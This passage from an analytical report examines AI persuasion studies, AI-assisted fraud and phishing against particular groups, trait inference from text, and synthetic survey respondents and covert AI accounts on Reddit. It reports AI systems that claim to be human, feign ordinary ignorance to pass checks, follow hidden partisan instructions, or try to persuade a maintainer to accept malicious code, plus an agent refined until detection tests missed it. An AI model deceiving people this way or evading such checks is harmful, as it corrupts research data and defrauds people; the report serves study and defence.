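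These numbers are illustrative, but they are based on reported figures. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) mentions a campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections in which 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied to the chatbot. News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find* reports that about one in ten Canadian and Polish participants changed their voting intention, compared with one in 25 Americans, and that a third to a half of the persuasive effect remained after a month.

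Treating a 10-point shift as 10 per cent of people changing sides is a simplification. An average shift of 10 points could also mean that everyone became slightly less certain and nobody changed sides. Moving one link at a time shows what matters:

| Change to the example | Lasting changes |
|---|---|
| None | 400 |
| Tailoring makes each conversation a twentieth more persuasive | 420 |
| Twice as many people converse | 800 |
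| Only 14 per cent of the effect lasts, as it did after five to ten months | 140 |

The second row uses the average gain from tailoring in the *Science* study. Demographic fidelity could matter much more if it got more people to reply, for example because a message appeared to come from someone like them. None of these experiments measured that effect, because all the participants had already agreed to take part.

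There are reasons to doubt that fidelity would help much even there. Someone could use a simulated audience to choose the opening message, but such audiences tend to leave out the rare person who replies. Replies are hard to get in any case. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to offer them a free chatbot and payment, and 4,423 enrolled, which is fewer than one in a thousand. (They were asking for months of participation, of course, which is a lot more than a reply.)

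Posing as a human might also make the conversation itself less effective. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot argued with people about questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought it was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it. A false identity could therefore increase $c$ and reduce $d$.

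### The case that real effects are small

Tadepalli looked for signs of AI persuasion in the midterms and found none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He also points out that known influence operations have rarely reached a real audience.

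The election result is weak evidence about how persuasive AI is. Most of the money went on advertisements, which are very different from a 14-minute conversation, and Republicans might have done even worse without them. Too few voters used the chatbots for any effect to show in the results. If 1.7 per cent of targeted voters replied and those people moved by 10 points, the average shift among everyone targeted would be 0.17 points, too small to detect given a four-point polling error. But the low reply rate also supports Tadepalli's broader argument that AI can be persuasive in conversation and still change very little, because few people take part.

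Simon (2026) makes a similar case in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, thinks getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, once the cost of reaching people is included, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. A saving of a quarter to a half is useful to a campaign, but it is much smaller than the near-zero cost of generating the text would suggest.

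Linch gives more weight to the apparent lack of real-world effects than to the experiments, and guesses that current AI falls between an average person and an average professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and holding a crowd's attention. A short text conversation about policy barely tests those skills. The AI beat the debaters in a format that rewarded fast writing, so its win is consistent with this lower rating.

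### The case for concern

Small effects could add up if people talk to the same assistant every day. The field experiment's weekly surveys showed no sign of this. But over the eight weeks, participants whose chatbot argued for basic income averaged only 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, and those whose chatbot argued against it averaged 1.8. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people who discuss politics with a chatbot every evening.

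A company that controls a popular assistant also avoids the steps where persuasion is most likely to fail, because its users are already talking to it. If covert instructions shifted its users' votes by 1 percentage point, as in the basic income estimate, that could decide a close election. But the confidence interval for that estimate runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the true effect could be zero.

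Such a company would still face obstacles. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with its assistant Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. They also argue that outsiders could catch covert persuasion by regularly asking a chatbot the same questions and checking its answers for political shifts. The chatbot Grok was easy to catch in May 2025, when it brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball. A subtler slant in answers to questions that people already ask might go unnoticed for longer. Neither approach needs a demographically faithful model, so restricting the simulation of groups would not prevent either.

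Current results may also be a poor guide to later models. In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch argues that AI could soon exceed the best human manipulators and do lasting damage by spreading false beliefs or locking people into preferences they would have rejected after better reflection. This is a forecast, and he thinks current systems are within the human range.

Surveys of average opinion would miss the harm from an attack that needs to convince only one person. For example, the AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes a model that, during a cyber security test, tried to persuade the maintainer of some open-source software to accept malicious code.

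Even a large experiment can also miss rare harms. Suppose researchers looked for a serious harm among the 1,422 people who had the covert chatbot and found no cases. By a standard rule of thumb, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 divided by 1,422, or about 0.2 per cent, which would mean about 2,100 victims among a million users.

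## Assessing the risk of fraud against particular groups

A fraud can be profitable with very few victims, so an assessor needs to know whether a demographically faithful model would increase the number of victims or the amount each one loses.

A fraudster has to find people worth approaching, gain their trust and get money out of them. A model's knowledge of people of a particular age, income or background could help at every stage, but so could fluent writing, automation and stolen data, and most experiments change several of these at once.

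### Affinity fraud

Criminals exploited group membership long before AI. In affinity fraud, the offender belongs or pretends to belong to a community, such as a church, an immigrant neighbourhood or a profession, and abuses the trust between its members. Bernard Madoff, whose investment fraud collapsed in 2008, found many of his victims among fellow American Jews and their charities.

A language model could give an outsider the vocabulary, customs and worries that members of a group share, but not mutual friends or a good reputation built over decades. Those probably mattered much more to Madoff's victims than the way he wrote. Online communities may be more exposed, because their members often know each other only through text.

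Offenders can also exploit a group without claiming to belong to it. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists a scheme against Chinese speakers in the United States. The criminals posed as American health insurers and Chinese police, so they needed to know the victims' language and which authorities the victims would take seriously, but not how to pass as members of the group.

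### Finding victims

Someone could use a simulated audience to guess which group would fall for a particular lie. But simulated audiences tend to leave out the unusual people who would respond, and fraudsters can find those people by contacting huge numbers of strangers and seeing who answers.

In romance-baiting scams, the offender builds a friendship or romance over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in the industry in Southeast Asia, including 115 low-level workers, most of whom were survivors of human trafficking. Workers contacted people in bulk and dropped anyone who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply. They learned their targets' ages, jobs and home cities by asking in the first few conversations. A model that can predict what the average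 60-year-old thinks would add little to what workers already learn by asking.

Knowledge about groups might be more useful for deciding where to look for victims. People sort themselves into communities on social media, where reported losses to scams are eight times higher than in 2020, according to *Reported losses to scams on social media eight times higher* (2026) by the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. But finding a community, such as a forum for widowers, takes only a search engine.

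### Inferring age, place and income from text

A fraudster who does not want to ask can have a model infer a person's traits from what that person has written. This is the reverse of what a demographically faithful model does. Such a model starts with a trait $T$ and produces text $x$ that people with the trait might write. Bayes' theorem connects the two tasks:

$$P(T \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid T)\,P(T)}{P(x)}.$$

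A model that knew exactly how every group writes could therefore work out the most likely group from the writing. In practice, a few concrete clues often tell it more than style does. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of someone who complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and remembers coming home from school in 2010 to watch the opening of the Asian Games. The first clue points to Doha, and the second to an age of about 28 to 33. (The age is less certain than it looks. Six-year-olds come home from school too, so the writer could be as young as 22.)

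*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) reports the best-known measurement. GPT-4 read the comments of 520 Reddit users and guessed traits such as age, location and income. Its first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. Human readers of the profiles supplied the correct answers, so the figure applies to users who had revealed enough for a careful person to infer these traits.

Models have improved since then, but *Beyond PII* (2025) notes that researchers lack real-world datasets for testing such inferences. Accuracy on a random person's messages may therefore differ from 85 per cent, or from any later score. *Beyond PII* also warns that software for stripping names from a text does little about indirect clues such as landmarks.

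Accuracy also depends on what counts as an answer. The test in *GraphProfiler* (2026) has the model place income in one of four bands, from low to very high, which is much easier than estimating a salary. The instructions forbid guessing from stereotypes and tell the model to answer "Unknown" if the text doesn't support a conclusion. A fraudster would have no reason to forbid such guesses, and the model's knowledge of groups might then help by filling gaps with whatever is typical of people who share the target's known traits.

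Even an accurate model makes many mistakes when used to find members of a small group. Suppose that 500 of a forum's 10,000 members are over 75, and that a model identifies 85 per cent of them but also wrongly labels 15 per cent of the other members as over 75. It would select 425 members who are over 75 and 1,425 who are not, so only 23 per cent of its selections would be right. So many errors would ruin a fraud that needs weeks of work per victim, but would hardly matter to someone sending emails for a few cents each.

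### Winning trust by email

In phishing, someone sends a message under a false identity to get the recipient to click a link or hand over information. In spear phishing, the message is tailored to the recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 people, mainly through universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and then randomly divided them into four groups.

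| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| AI, with a person checking and correcting | 56% |

The AI looked up each recipient and wrote them a separate email. The human experts sent everybody in their group the same email, designed to appeal to students and researchers. The equal click rates suggest that tailoring a message to a group can be as effective as tailoring it to each person. But each group in the experiment had only about 25 people, so the true rates could differ by almost 30 percentage points, and a different writer might have done better or worse with the same approach. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates, but it is the journal version of this experiment, not a replication.

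A much larger field test found lower click rates. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent simulated phishing emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training. They reported a click rate of 10.0 per cent for AI-tailored emails, almost three times the rate for generic ones.

This comparison overstates the benefit of tailoring because most of the generic emails went to employees the researchers had found nothing about online, and these employees clicked less. The researchers also sent generic emails to 600 employees they had found public information about, which allows a fairer comparison.

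| Email | All recipients | Recipients with public information |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | about 4.9% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% | about 6.8% |
| Tailored by AI | – | 10.4% |
| Tailored by a person | – | 24.2% |

Among similar people, AI tailoring raised the click rate by about half, from 6.8 to 10.4 per cent of delivered emails, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points on the difference. The other rows also give shares of delivered emails, while the 10.0 per cent figure is the share of emails sent.

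Some of that gain may have come from the subject of the emails. The generic AI email was an invitation to a survey, while the tailored ones were mostly about conferences, seminars and collaborations. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), another test at an educational organisation, shows how much the subject can matter. In that test, 17.6 per cent of recipients clicked on a model's email about a timely topic, and 0.5 per cent clicked on its email about a common phishing topic.

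More information about the target didn't help the AI. Click rates on its emails were 12.7 and 12.1 per cent for employees with little or moderate public information, but 6.3 per cent for those with the most. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI paraphrased long profiles and strayed from their content, so the emails became vaguer. A security researcher who spent seven minutes per person using the same kind of information did far better than the AI, which suggests that stronger models could improve a lot. Czybik and colleagues used only models they could run on their own hardware.

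### When details give the fraud away

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, studied how detail affects trust. They had 180 American workers each judge eight phishing emails that GPT-4o had written at four levels of detail. The lowest level used only the name of the workplace, while the highest added the person's name, job and duties, as well as a colleague and a shared project. The participants knew that the emails were simulated.

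Average ratings of how convincing the emails were rose from 56.6 out of 100 at the lowest level to 64.3 at the highest. The share of people who said they would open the link rose from 32 to 43 per cent. Among those who would not, the share who would report the email fell from 37 to 28 per cent, and more would delete it. The drop in reporting is bad for defenders because a security team can warn other employees only if somebody reports the first email.

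Details also backfired, as when one message mentioned lesson plans to someone who doesn't write any. About a third of the comments on personal relevance described it as a reason for suspicion. Tone mattered too. One person found a greeting "way too white collar for the people I am interacting with". A demographically faithful model might avoid that mistake in tone, because it concerns how a group talks rather than a fact about an individual. But the study didn't measure how much such mistakes reduce a message's success.

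Francia and colleagues found no significant differences by age or gender in the ratings or in the effect of detail, but with 180 people, they could have missed modest differences. Czybik and colleagues had no demographic data about their recipients, but they cite earlier work that found no clear relationship between demographics and susceptibility to phishing.

Older people receive the most attention. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) describes a test, run with Reuters journalists, of AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers in California. Each received one to three emails, and 12 people (11 per cent) clicked on at least one. With a sample this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 6 and 18 per cent.

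The study had no younger participants and no emails written for a different group. It therefore shows that AI-written emails can deceive some older people, but not that older people are easier to deceive or that targeting them made the emails more effective. Comparing the 11 per cent with the 54 per cent among Heiding's earlier participants would also be a mistake, because the emails and recruitment were so different.

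### Winning trust over a week

A romance-baiting scam depends on a long relationship, unlike a phishing email, which has to work within seconds. Gressel and colleagues simulated the trust-building stage with 22 volunteers, who each exchanged text messages with two partners for a week. They believed both partners were human, but one was an AI. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 per cent of the volunteers, compared with 18 per cent for the human partners.

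These percentages represent about ten people and four people. Since every volunteer dealt with both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how much the two groups overlap. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time if the four were all among the ten, and 18 per cent of the time if none were. Some volunteers may also simply have preferred the productivity app the AI recommended to the puzzle app the humans recommended.

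The difference in trust is better evidence. Volunteers rated the AI significantly higher than the human partners on an overall trust score (p = 0.007) and sent it 70 to 80 per cent of their messages. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, while real scammers have months of practice. The volunteers had also agreed to spend at least 15 minutes a day with each partner, so the study didn't test whether an AI could get a stranger to start talking.

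Demographic matching probably had little to do with the AI's success. It used only two personas, a man from Mumbai and a woman from Delhi, both in their early thirties, while the volunteers came from 12 countries and were aged 18 to over 65. The human partners had similar personas. Volunteers praised the AI for being attentive and a good listener, which it could be by responding to what they said, without resembling them.

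Real scammers seem to choose personas that require little knowledge, and a shallow imitation is enough if nobody tests it. One survivor told the researchers that she had to pose as a woman in a line of business that most men would not ask many questions about.

### Obtaining the money

In the scam operation that Gressel and colleagues mapped in most detail, 87 per cent of about 300 staff contacted victims and built trust with them. Senior specialists then took over to get the money, and insiders considered this stage too important to leave to a machine. This stage also needs fake investment platforms and a way to launder the proceeds, which a language model's knowledge of a group cannot supply.

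The group's habits could still matter, such as which banks its members use or whether they are comfortable with cryptocurrency. In 2025, Americans reported losing the most money through bank payments, followed by cryptocurrency, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Some frauds depend on someone coming to the victim's door. The FBI received only about 725 complaints about couriers who collected gold or cash from victims, but the losses came to $311.8 million, an average of about $430,000 per complaint.

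Payment is therefore a good place to stop a fraud, even if the deception has worked. One of the older volunteers who clicked in Heiding and Lermen's study, an 85-year-old retired doctor, had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

### Reported losses and the share linked to AI

Americans reported losses of $20.9 billion to the FBI's complaint centre in 2025, 26 per cent more than in 2024. Losses rose steeply with age.

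| Age | Complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 31,254 | $67 million | $2,100 |
| 20–29 | 112,069 | $563 million | $5,000 |
| 30–39 | 153,293 | $1.7 billion | $11,000 |
| 40–49 | 167,066 | $3.0 billion | $18,000 |
| 50–59 | 124,820 | $3.7 billion | $30,000 |
| 60 and over | 201,266 | $7.7 billion | $38,500 |

About $4 billion of losses came from complaints that gave no age. Older people tend to have more savings to lose, so their larger losses don't prove that they are more gullible. In the FTC's 2023 data, people aged 60 and over were less likely than younger adults to report losing money, but those who did often lost more. Among people aged 80 and over, the median loss was $1,450. Total reported losses among people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, and the FTC (2025) attributes the increase largely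 to losses of more than $100,000 each.

The types of fraud also differ in whom they hurt and in how often victims mention AI:

| Type of fraud | Reported losses | Share lost by people 60 and over | Share from complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | 41% | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | 19% | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2.1 billion | 49% | 0.9% |
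| Romance and false friendship | $929 million | 63% | 2.0% |
| Posing as government | $798 million | 52% | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, criminals typically pose as a manager or supplier to divert a company's payments. The FTC separately counted about $16 billion in losses for 2025, and the FTC (2026) puts losses to impostors of all kinds at $3.5 billion. The FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies, so adding its total to the FBI's could count some losses twice.

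Complaints that mentioned AI accounted for $893 million of the losses reported to the FBI, or 4.3 per cent. The share was almost the same among people aged 60 and over, at 4.5 per cent, so there is no sign in these complaints that criminals use AI especially against older people. But the FBI thinks many victims don't realise when a scammer has used AI. The AI label also covers cloned voices and fake videos of celebrities, and it doesn't identify cases in which a language model imitated a particular group.

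The overall growth in losses can't settle the question either. Losses reported to the FBI rose from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in the last weeks of that period.

### Separating fidelity from other advantages

Automation has the clearest effect. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research and write a tailored email by hand, while their AI did it for around 4 cents. If one recipient in 10,000 lost $500, each email would earn the fraudster 5 cents on average. An email that cost 4 cents would make a profit of 1 cent, whereas one that took half an hour of human work would lose money. If a closer match with the group produced 10% more victims, each email would earn 5.5 cents and the profit would rise by half, to 1.5 cents. A gain that looks negligible in an experiment could therefore make a fraud much more attractive.

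Fluent AI writing is most useful to fraudsters who don't write the victim's language well. Czybik's generic AI email did no better overall than the one written by a person. But all 34 scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day. They used it to translate, draft replies and polish their tone, for instance to sound like an upper-class professional. This last use is the closest example in the interviews to demographic fidelity, though it may require little more than good grammar and a stereotype.

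Personal data has a different effect from knowledge about a group. The participants in Francia's experiment supplied their colleagues' names and projects, which a real attacker would have to find or steal. No model can deduce a colleague's name from someone's age and occupation, however faithfully it represents the group. An attacker who already has personal data may have less need to guess what is typical of people like the victim.

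### An experiment that would isolate fidelity

To measure what demographic fidelity adds, researchers should have one model generate every message, on the same subject, at the same length and with the same personal facts. They would randomly assign participants to a message in a neutral voice, the voice of their own group, or the voice of another group. Before the experiment, other members of each group would judge whether the messages in their group's voice sounded authentic. Without that check, a null result might only mean that the model imitated the group poorly.

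Participants would agree to receive some deceptive messages over several weeks, mixed with genuine ones, but would not know which were which. They would decide what to do with money that the researchers had placed in a study account. The researchers would refund any loss and explain the deception immediately. They would also count how many people reported the false messages and how many rejected genuine ones, because a group that distrusts all messages may avoid fraud but also ignore genuine messages from its bank.

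Such an experiment would need many participants. If 10 per cent of people sent money after the neutral message and 12 per cent after the matched one, then, with the usual 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power, each group would need

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.12 \times 0.88)}{0.02^2} \approx 3{,}800$$

people. The romance-baiting trial had 22 participants in total.

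Neither that trial nor any of the phishing experiments made this comparison. Francia and colleagues came closest because the same model wrote all their messages. However, they varied facts about each person's job rather than how well the message matched a group, and they recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. Czybik's field test had enough people and measured real clicks. A university could add the missing comparison to similar security training, but it would have to let people opt out, which the training in Czybik's study did not.

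## Detecting fake survey respondents and fake public opinion

A fraudster who poses as a member of a group has to win over a particular person, but a fake survey respondent only has to get past the survey firm's checks. After that, its answers count as much as a real person's. Similarly, invented members of the public in an online debate can make a view look more popular than it is, even if nobody finds their arguments convincing.

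Fake answers can do damage even on subjects with no obvious political stakes. *Using Epidemiological Test Diagnostics to Select Fraud Detection Methods* (2026) analyses a large Californian survey about specialist medical care for children. The survey drew 1.4 fraudulent responses for every valid one, and the fraudulent responses reported more care and shorter waits than the valid ones. If the researchers had kept these, they would have overestimated families' access to specialists.

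### Why a plausible profile gets through

Survey firms designed most of their checks for two older problems: people who click through a survey without reading it, and simple bots (programs that fill in forms automatically) that answer at random or paste the same text into every box. Both give answers that don't fit together, so a firm can include a question that tells people to pick "disagree", or ask for their age at the start and their year of birth at the end. These checks assume that careful, coherent answers come from careful people. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a 2026 review, concludes that this assumption no longer holds.

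A language model conditioned on a persona reads every instruction, and if its persona and earlier answers stay in its context, the age it gives will match its year of birth. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025), a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested how well the old checks work against such a system. Westwood used OpenAI's o4-mini to build a synthetic respondent, an AI system that answers a survey while passing as a human participant, and gave it a new persona for each run, with traits drawn in roughly the proportions of the American population. It took 20 different attention checks 300 times each and failed 10 of the 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent.

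The system also avoided showing more ability than a human respondent would. Researchers sometimes set "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for an AI but that almost no person can do, such as reciting the Constitution word for word. The system declined 97.7 per cent of them. When asked to name state capitals, personas with a postgraduate degree got 95.5 per cent right, while those who had not finished high school got 30 per cent.

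None of this required much fidelity. Westwood was trying only to produce questionnaires that a reasonable researcher would accept, not to reproduce the population's opinions. Some of the results are caricatures. For example, no persona under 30 owned a home. But a firm that checks questionnaires one at a time will see nothing odd about a 27-year-old tenant. Kumagae and Kaneko found that simulated people hold combinations of views that are rare or absent among humans, but this doesn't help much in detecting fakes either, because many real people are unusual too.

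Asking respondents whether they are human doesn't expose an AI system instructed to pretend that it is. Westwood's system always claimed to be human, as did seven of the nine other models he tried. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, tried consumer assistants from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity that can operate a web browser by themselves. By contrast, these often identified themselves as AI and refused to answer surveys meant for people.

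### How few false answers can reverse a poll

Take a poll of 1,500 people that splits 51 to 49, or 765 to 735. The leader is ahead by 30, so 31 added answers for the trailing side change the leader, at 766 to 765. Those 31 are 2 per cent of the enlarged sample of 1,531. In general, the number of added answers has to exceed

$$d \times n,$$

where $d$ is the lead as a share of the sample and $n$ is the number of genuine answers. A 10-point lead in the same poll would take 151.

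Westwood did a similar calculation for seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 presidential campaign, which averaged about 1,600 respondents each. Between 10 and 52 false answers would have changed the leader, depending on the poll. He estimates that 55 to 97 would have put the new leader ahead by more than the margin of error, but this is probably too low. The two ranges differ by 45 answers, a little under 3 per cent of a typical sample, which is about the margin of error for one candidate's share. The margin for the gap between two candidates, which is the one that applies to a lead, is nearly twice as wide. In the 51–49 poll, giving the trailing side a lead that chance could not easily explain would take about 110 false answers, compared with about 70 using the narrower margin.

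A two-sentence instruction to favour the Republicans raised the share of synthetic respondents who chose the Republican candidate for 2028 from 38.3 to 97.3 per cent. Their stated party affiliation hardly changed, because the instruction also required them to report it accurately. A pollster who checked only that the sample had the right mix of Democrats and Republicans would therefore have missed the manipulation.

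Fake respondents can distort a poll even when whoever runs them only wants the participation fee. Without any partisan instruction, 56.3 per cent of Westwood's fake respondents preferred the Democratic candidate, giving that candidate an 18-point lead, although Democrats outnumbered Republicans among the personas by only a few points. If such respondents made up 5 per cent of an otherwise tied poll, the Democrat would appear to lead by 0.9 points.

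But getting 31 fakes into a poll is much harder than generating their answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood showed that an AI agent can complete a survey once someone gives it the link, but not that agents can join a survey firm's panel, build a credible history there and escape the checks that firms run across accounts. If a panel had 100,000 genuine members and invited members at random, an attacker would need about 2,000 fake members to get 31 into a poll of 1,500.

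Two of the objectors have ties to Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. *PNAS*, which published Westwood's study, rejected their reply. Their distinction is still sound, and Westwood himself notes that panels would have to select the fakes. He thinks surveys that anyone can join are the most exposed, while those that recruit by random telephone dialling or from address lists are probably immune.

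### What the tests catch and whom they exclude

Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, took three surveys from before 2020, so that every original answer was human, and had AI agents imitate individual respondents. Given one fake respondent and one real one, the best ordinary AI-text detector, which scores each answer separately, picked out the fake about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Looking for patterns across the whole questionnaire raised this to 75 per cent. The agents tended to skip fewer optional questions than real people did, and their answers varied less in length.

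Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 tests on AI agents, on people from seven online platforms and on 211 people who took the survey in person. More than 16 per cent of the in-person respondents failed each of some of the tests, which makes those tests unsuitable for detecting AI. The five best tests included a check for unnatural typing, a more elaborate reverse shibboleth, and instructions in transparent text that software reads but people don't see.

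Prolific has developed its own check. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports the check's results in a trial on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 by humans.

| Method | Fakes caught | Real people flagged | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention checks (Westwood) | 0.2% of attempts | – | Current models follow instructions too well |
| Text detectors (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie) | 12% | 5% | Answers are short, and personas vary the style |
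| Patterns across the questionnaire (same study) | 28% | 5% | Weaker if agents suppress the patterns |
| Five best tests together (Zhang and colleagues) | 100% of agents working alone | 2.4% | An agent designed around the tests evades them |
| Prolific's check | 125 of 125 | 0 of 124 | Outsiders cannot examine it |

In the poll with 1,500 real respondents and 31 fakes, checking questionnaire patterns would catch about 9 of the fakes and remove 75 real people. The five tests together would catch all 31 but remove about 36 real people, so more than half of those excluded would be genuine. Prolific's check might do better. It raised no false alarms among 124 people, but its true rate of false alarms could still be about 2.4 per cent.

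Losing 36 people at random would hardly affect a poll, but the people a detection test removes may have something in common, which could bias the results. A typing test could flag people who dictate their answers because of a disability. Xu and Malkin point out that a researcher can't distinguish someone who used AI to tidy up their English from someone who used it to write the whole answer, so a strict rule could disproportionately exclude people answering in a second language.

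Discouraging AI use has mixed results. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, suspected AI use fell but data quality got worse. On Prolific, they found no AI use among people they had simply asked not to use it.

Older tools do badly even against ordinary fraud. In the Californian survey, comparing age with year of birth caught one fraudulent response in five, and looking for duplicate IP addresses caught one in ten. The two best tools, both commercial, together missed about a quarter.

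### How many respondents are fake

Estimates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. The largest study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (2026), led by Andrew Gordon of Prolific, covered 5,200 respondents.

| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Other platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and Malkin | Any written answer apparently produced with AI help | over 80% | under 10% (Prolific only) |
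| Zhang and colleagues | Failing any of five tests | 41% | 6 to 20% |
| Gordon and colleagues | Signs of an automated respondent | 11 to 16% | 1% or less |

A failure rate isn't the same as the share of fakes, because some real people fail. If $F$ is the failure rate, $f$ the rate of false alarms among real people and $s$ the share of fakes that the tests catch, the share of fakes is

$$p = \frac{F - f}{s - f}.$$

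With Zhang's 2.4 per cent for $f$ and 100 per cent for $s$, this gives about 40 per cent for Mechanical Turk and 4 per cent for Prolific. Even the 4 per cent may be too high, since people at home, unsupervised, are probably more likely to paste text or look things up. It is also based on only 12 failures among 200 respondents, compared with 5 among the 211 people tested in person, and that difference could be chance. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, a commentary on the study, take its results as confirming that bots have significantly penetrated every major platform. Zhang and colleagues are more careful, and describe Prolific's failure rate as comparable to that of verified humans.

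Gordon and colleagues go further and argue that AI agents are a minor problem. The responses that their check flagged were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, whereas the AI chatbots they tried on the same survey outperformed humans on nearly all measures. This suggests that the flagged responses came from old-fashioned bots. Differences in the quality of human answers between platforms mattered several times more than AI did. Prolific paid for the study and sells access to respondents, so it benefits from this conclusion. Westwood, who declined an invitation to take part, told Retraction Watch that outsiders can't verify the results without access to the check.

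Researchers have also raised at least one false alarm. *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI* comes from researchers who had earlier suggested, from patterns in response times, that bots might have entered one of their Prolific datasets. After another researcher showed that such patterns can't establish this, they conceded the point, though they still think the danger is real.

### How long a test keeps working

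Zhang and colleagues invited independent experts to build agents that would beat their tests. The tests caught all six agents built without knowledge of the survey. Another designer, who knew every test and could practise on the survey, refined an agent repeatedly, and the tests never caught the refined version. The designer did not try to beat one of the five tests, to avoid breaking a web browser's terms of use. A test may therefore stop working once someone who understands it tries to evade it.

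Publishing a test for fake respondents lets other researchers check that it works, but people who build fake respondents can learn from it too. Tchernichovski and Jacoby call published detection research the source of the next evasions. Prolific has kept its check private, which protects it but leaves everyone else relying on the company's word. Zhang and colleagues recommend varying the tests from survey to survey so that nobody can prepare for them.

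Zhang and colleagues' undetected agent cost $6.23 per survey, when participants earned $1, and took 22.5 minutes, against about 8 for a human. They consider this reassuring, and it is for cheating motivated by money, but someone who wants to change a poll doesn't need to profit from each answer. At that price, the 31 answers would cost $193. The main obstacle would be the 2,000 or so accounts, which is a reason for survey firms to put at least as much effort into controlling who joins as into catching odd answers. Proof of identity would help, although Tchernichovski and Jacoby warn that it would drive away undocumented workers, political minorities and others with reason to avoid a register.

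### Invented people in an online debate

Survey firms can test their respondents, but users of an internet forum can only read what others post. In 2025 it emerged that researchers who said they were from the University of Zurich had secretly run AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posted more than a thousand comments and claimed to be, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

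These identities were part of the argument, since some readers may give more weight to criticism of Black Lives Matter when it seems to come from a Black man, and they have no way to check that it does. According to Dataconomy (2025), no user flagged the accounts during the experiment, though some may have been suspicious and not reported them.

The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". The users had not consented, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI. The researchers defended the experiment by citing the potential benefits of what they could learn. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but that the principal investigator had received a warning. Reddit banned the accounts. In 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands'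 Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the university says it is investigating and that the results will not be published.

The moderators' objection seems right. The researchers could have recruited volunteers, as Gressel and colleagues did when they simulated romance-baiting scams. The experiment is still evidence that AI accounts with invented backgrounds can take part in a busy forum without anyone reporting them as fake. It provides little evidence about whether the backgrounds made the arguments more persuasive. Testing that would require comparing them with the same arguments from accounts that claimed no particular identity.

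### Coordinated personas

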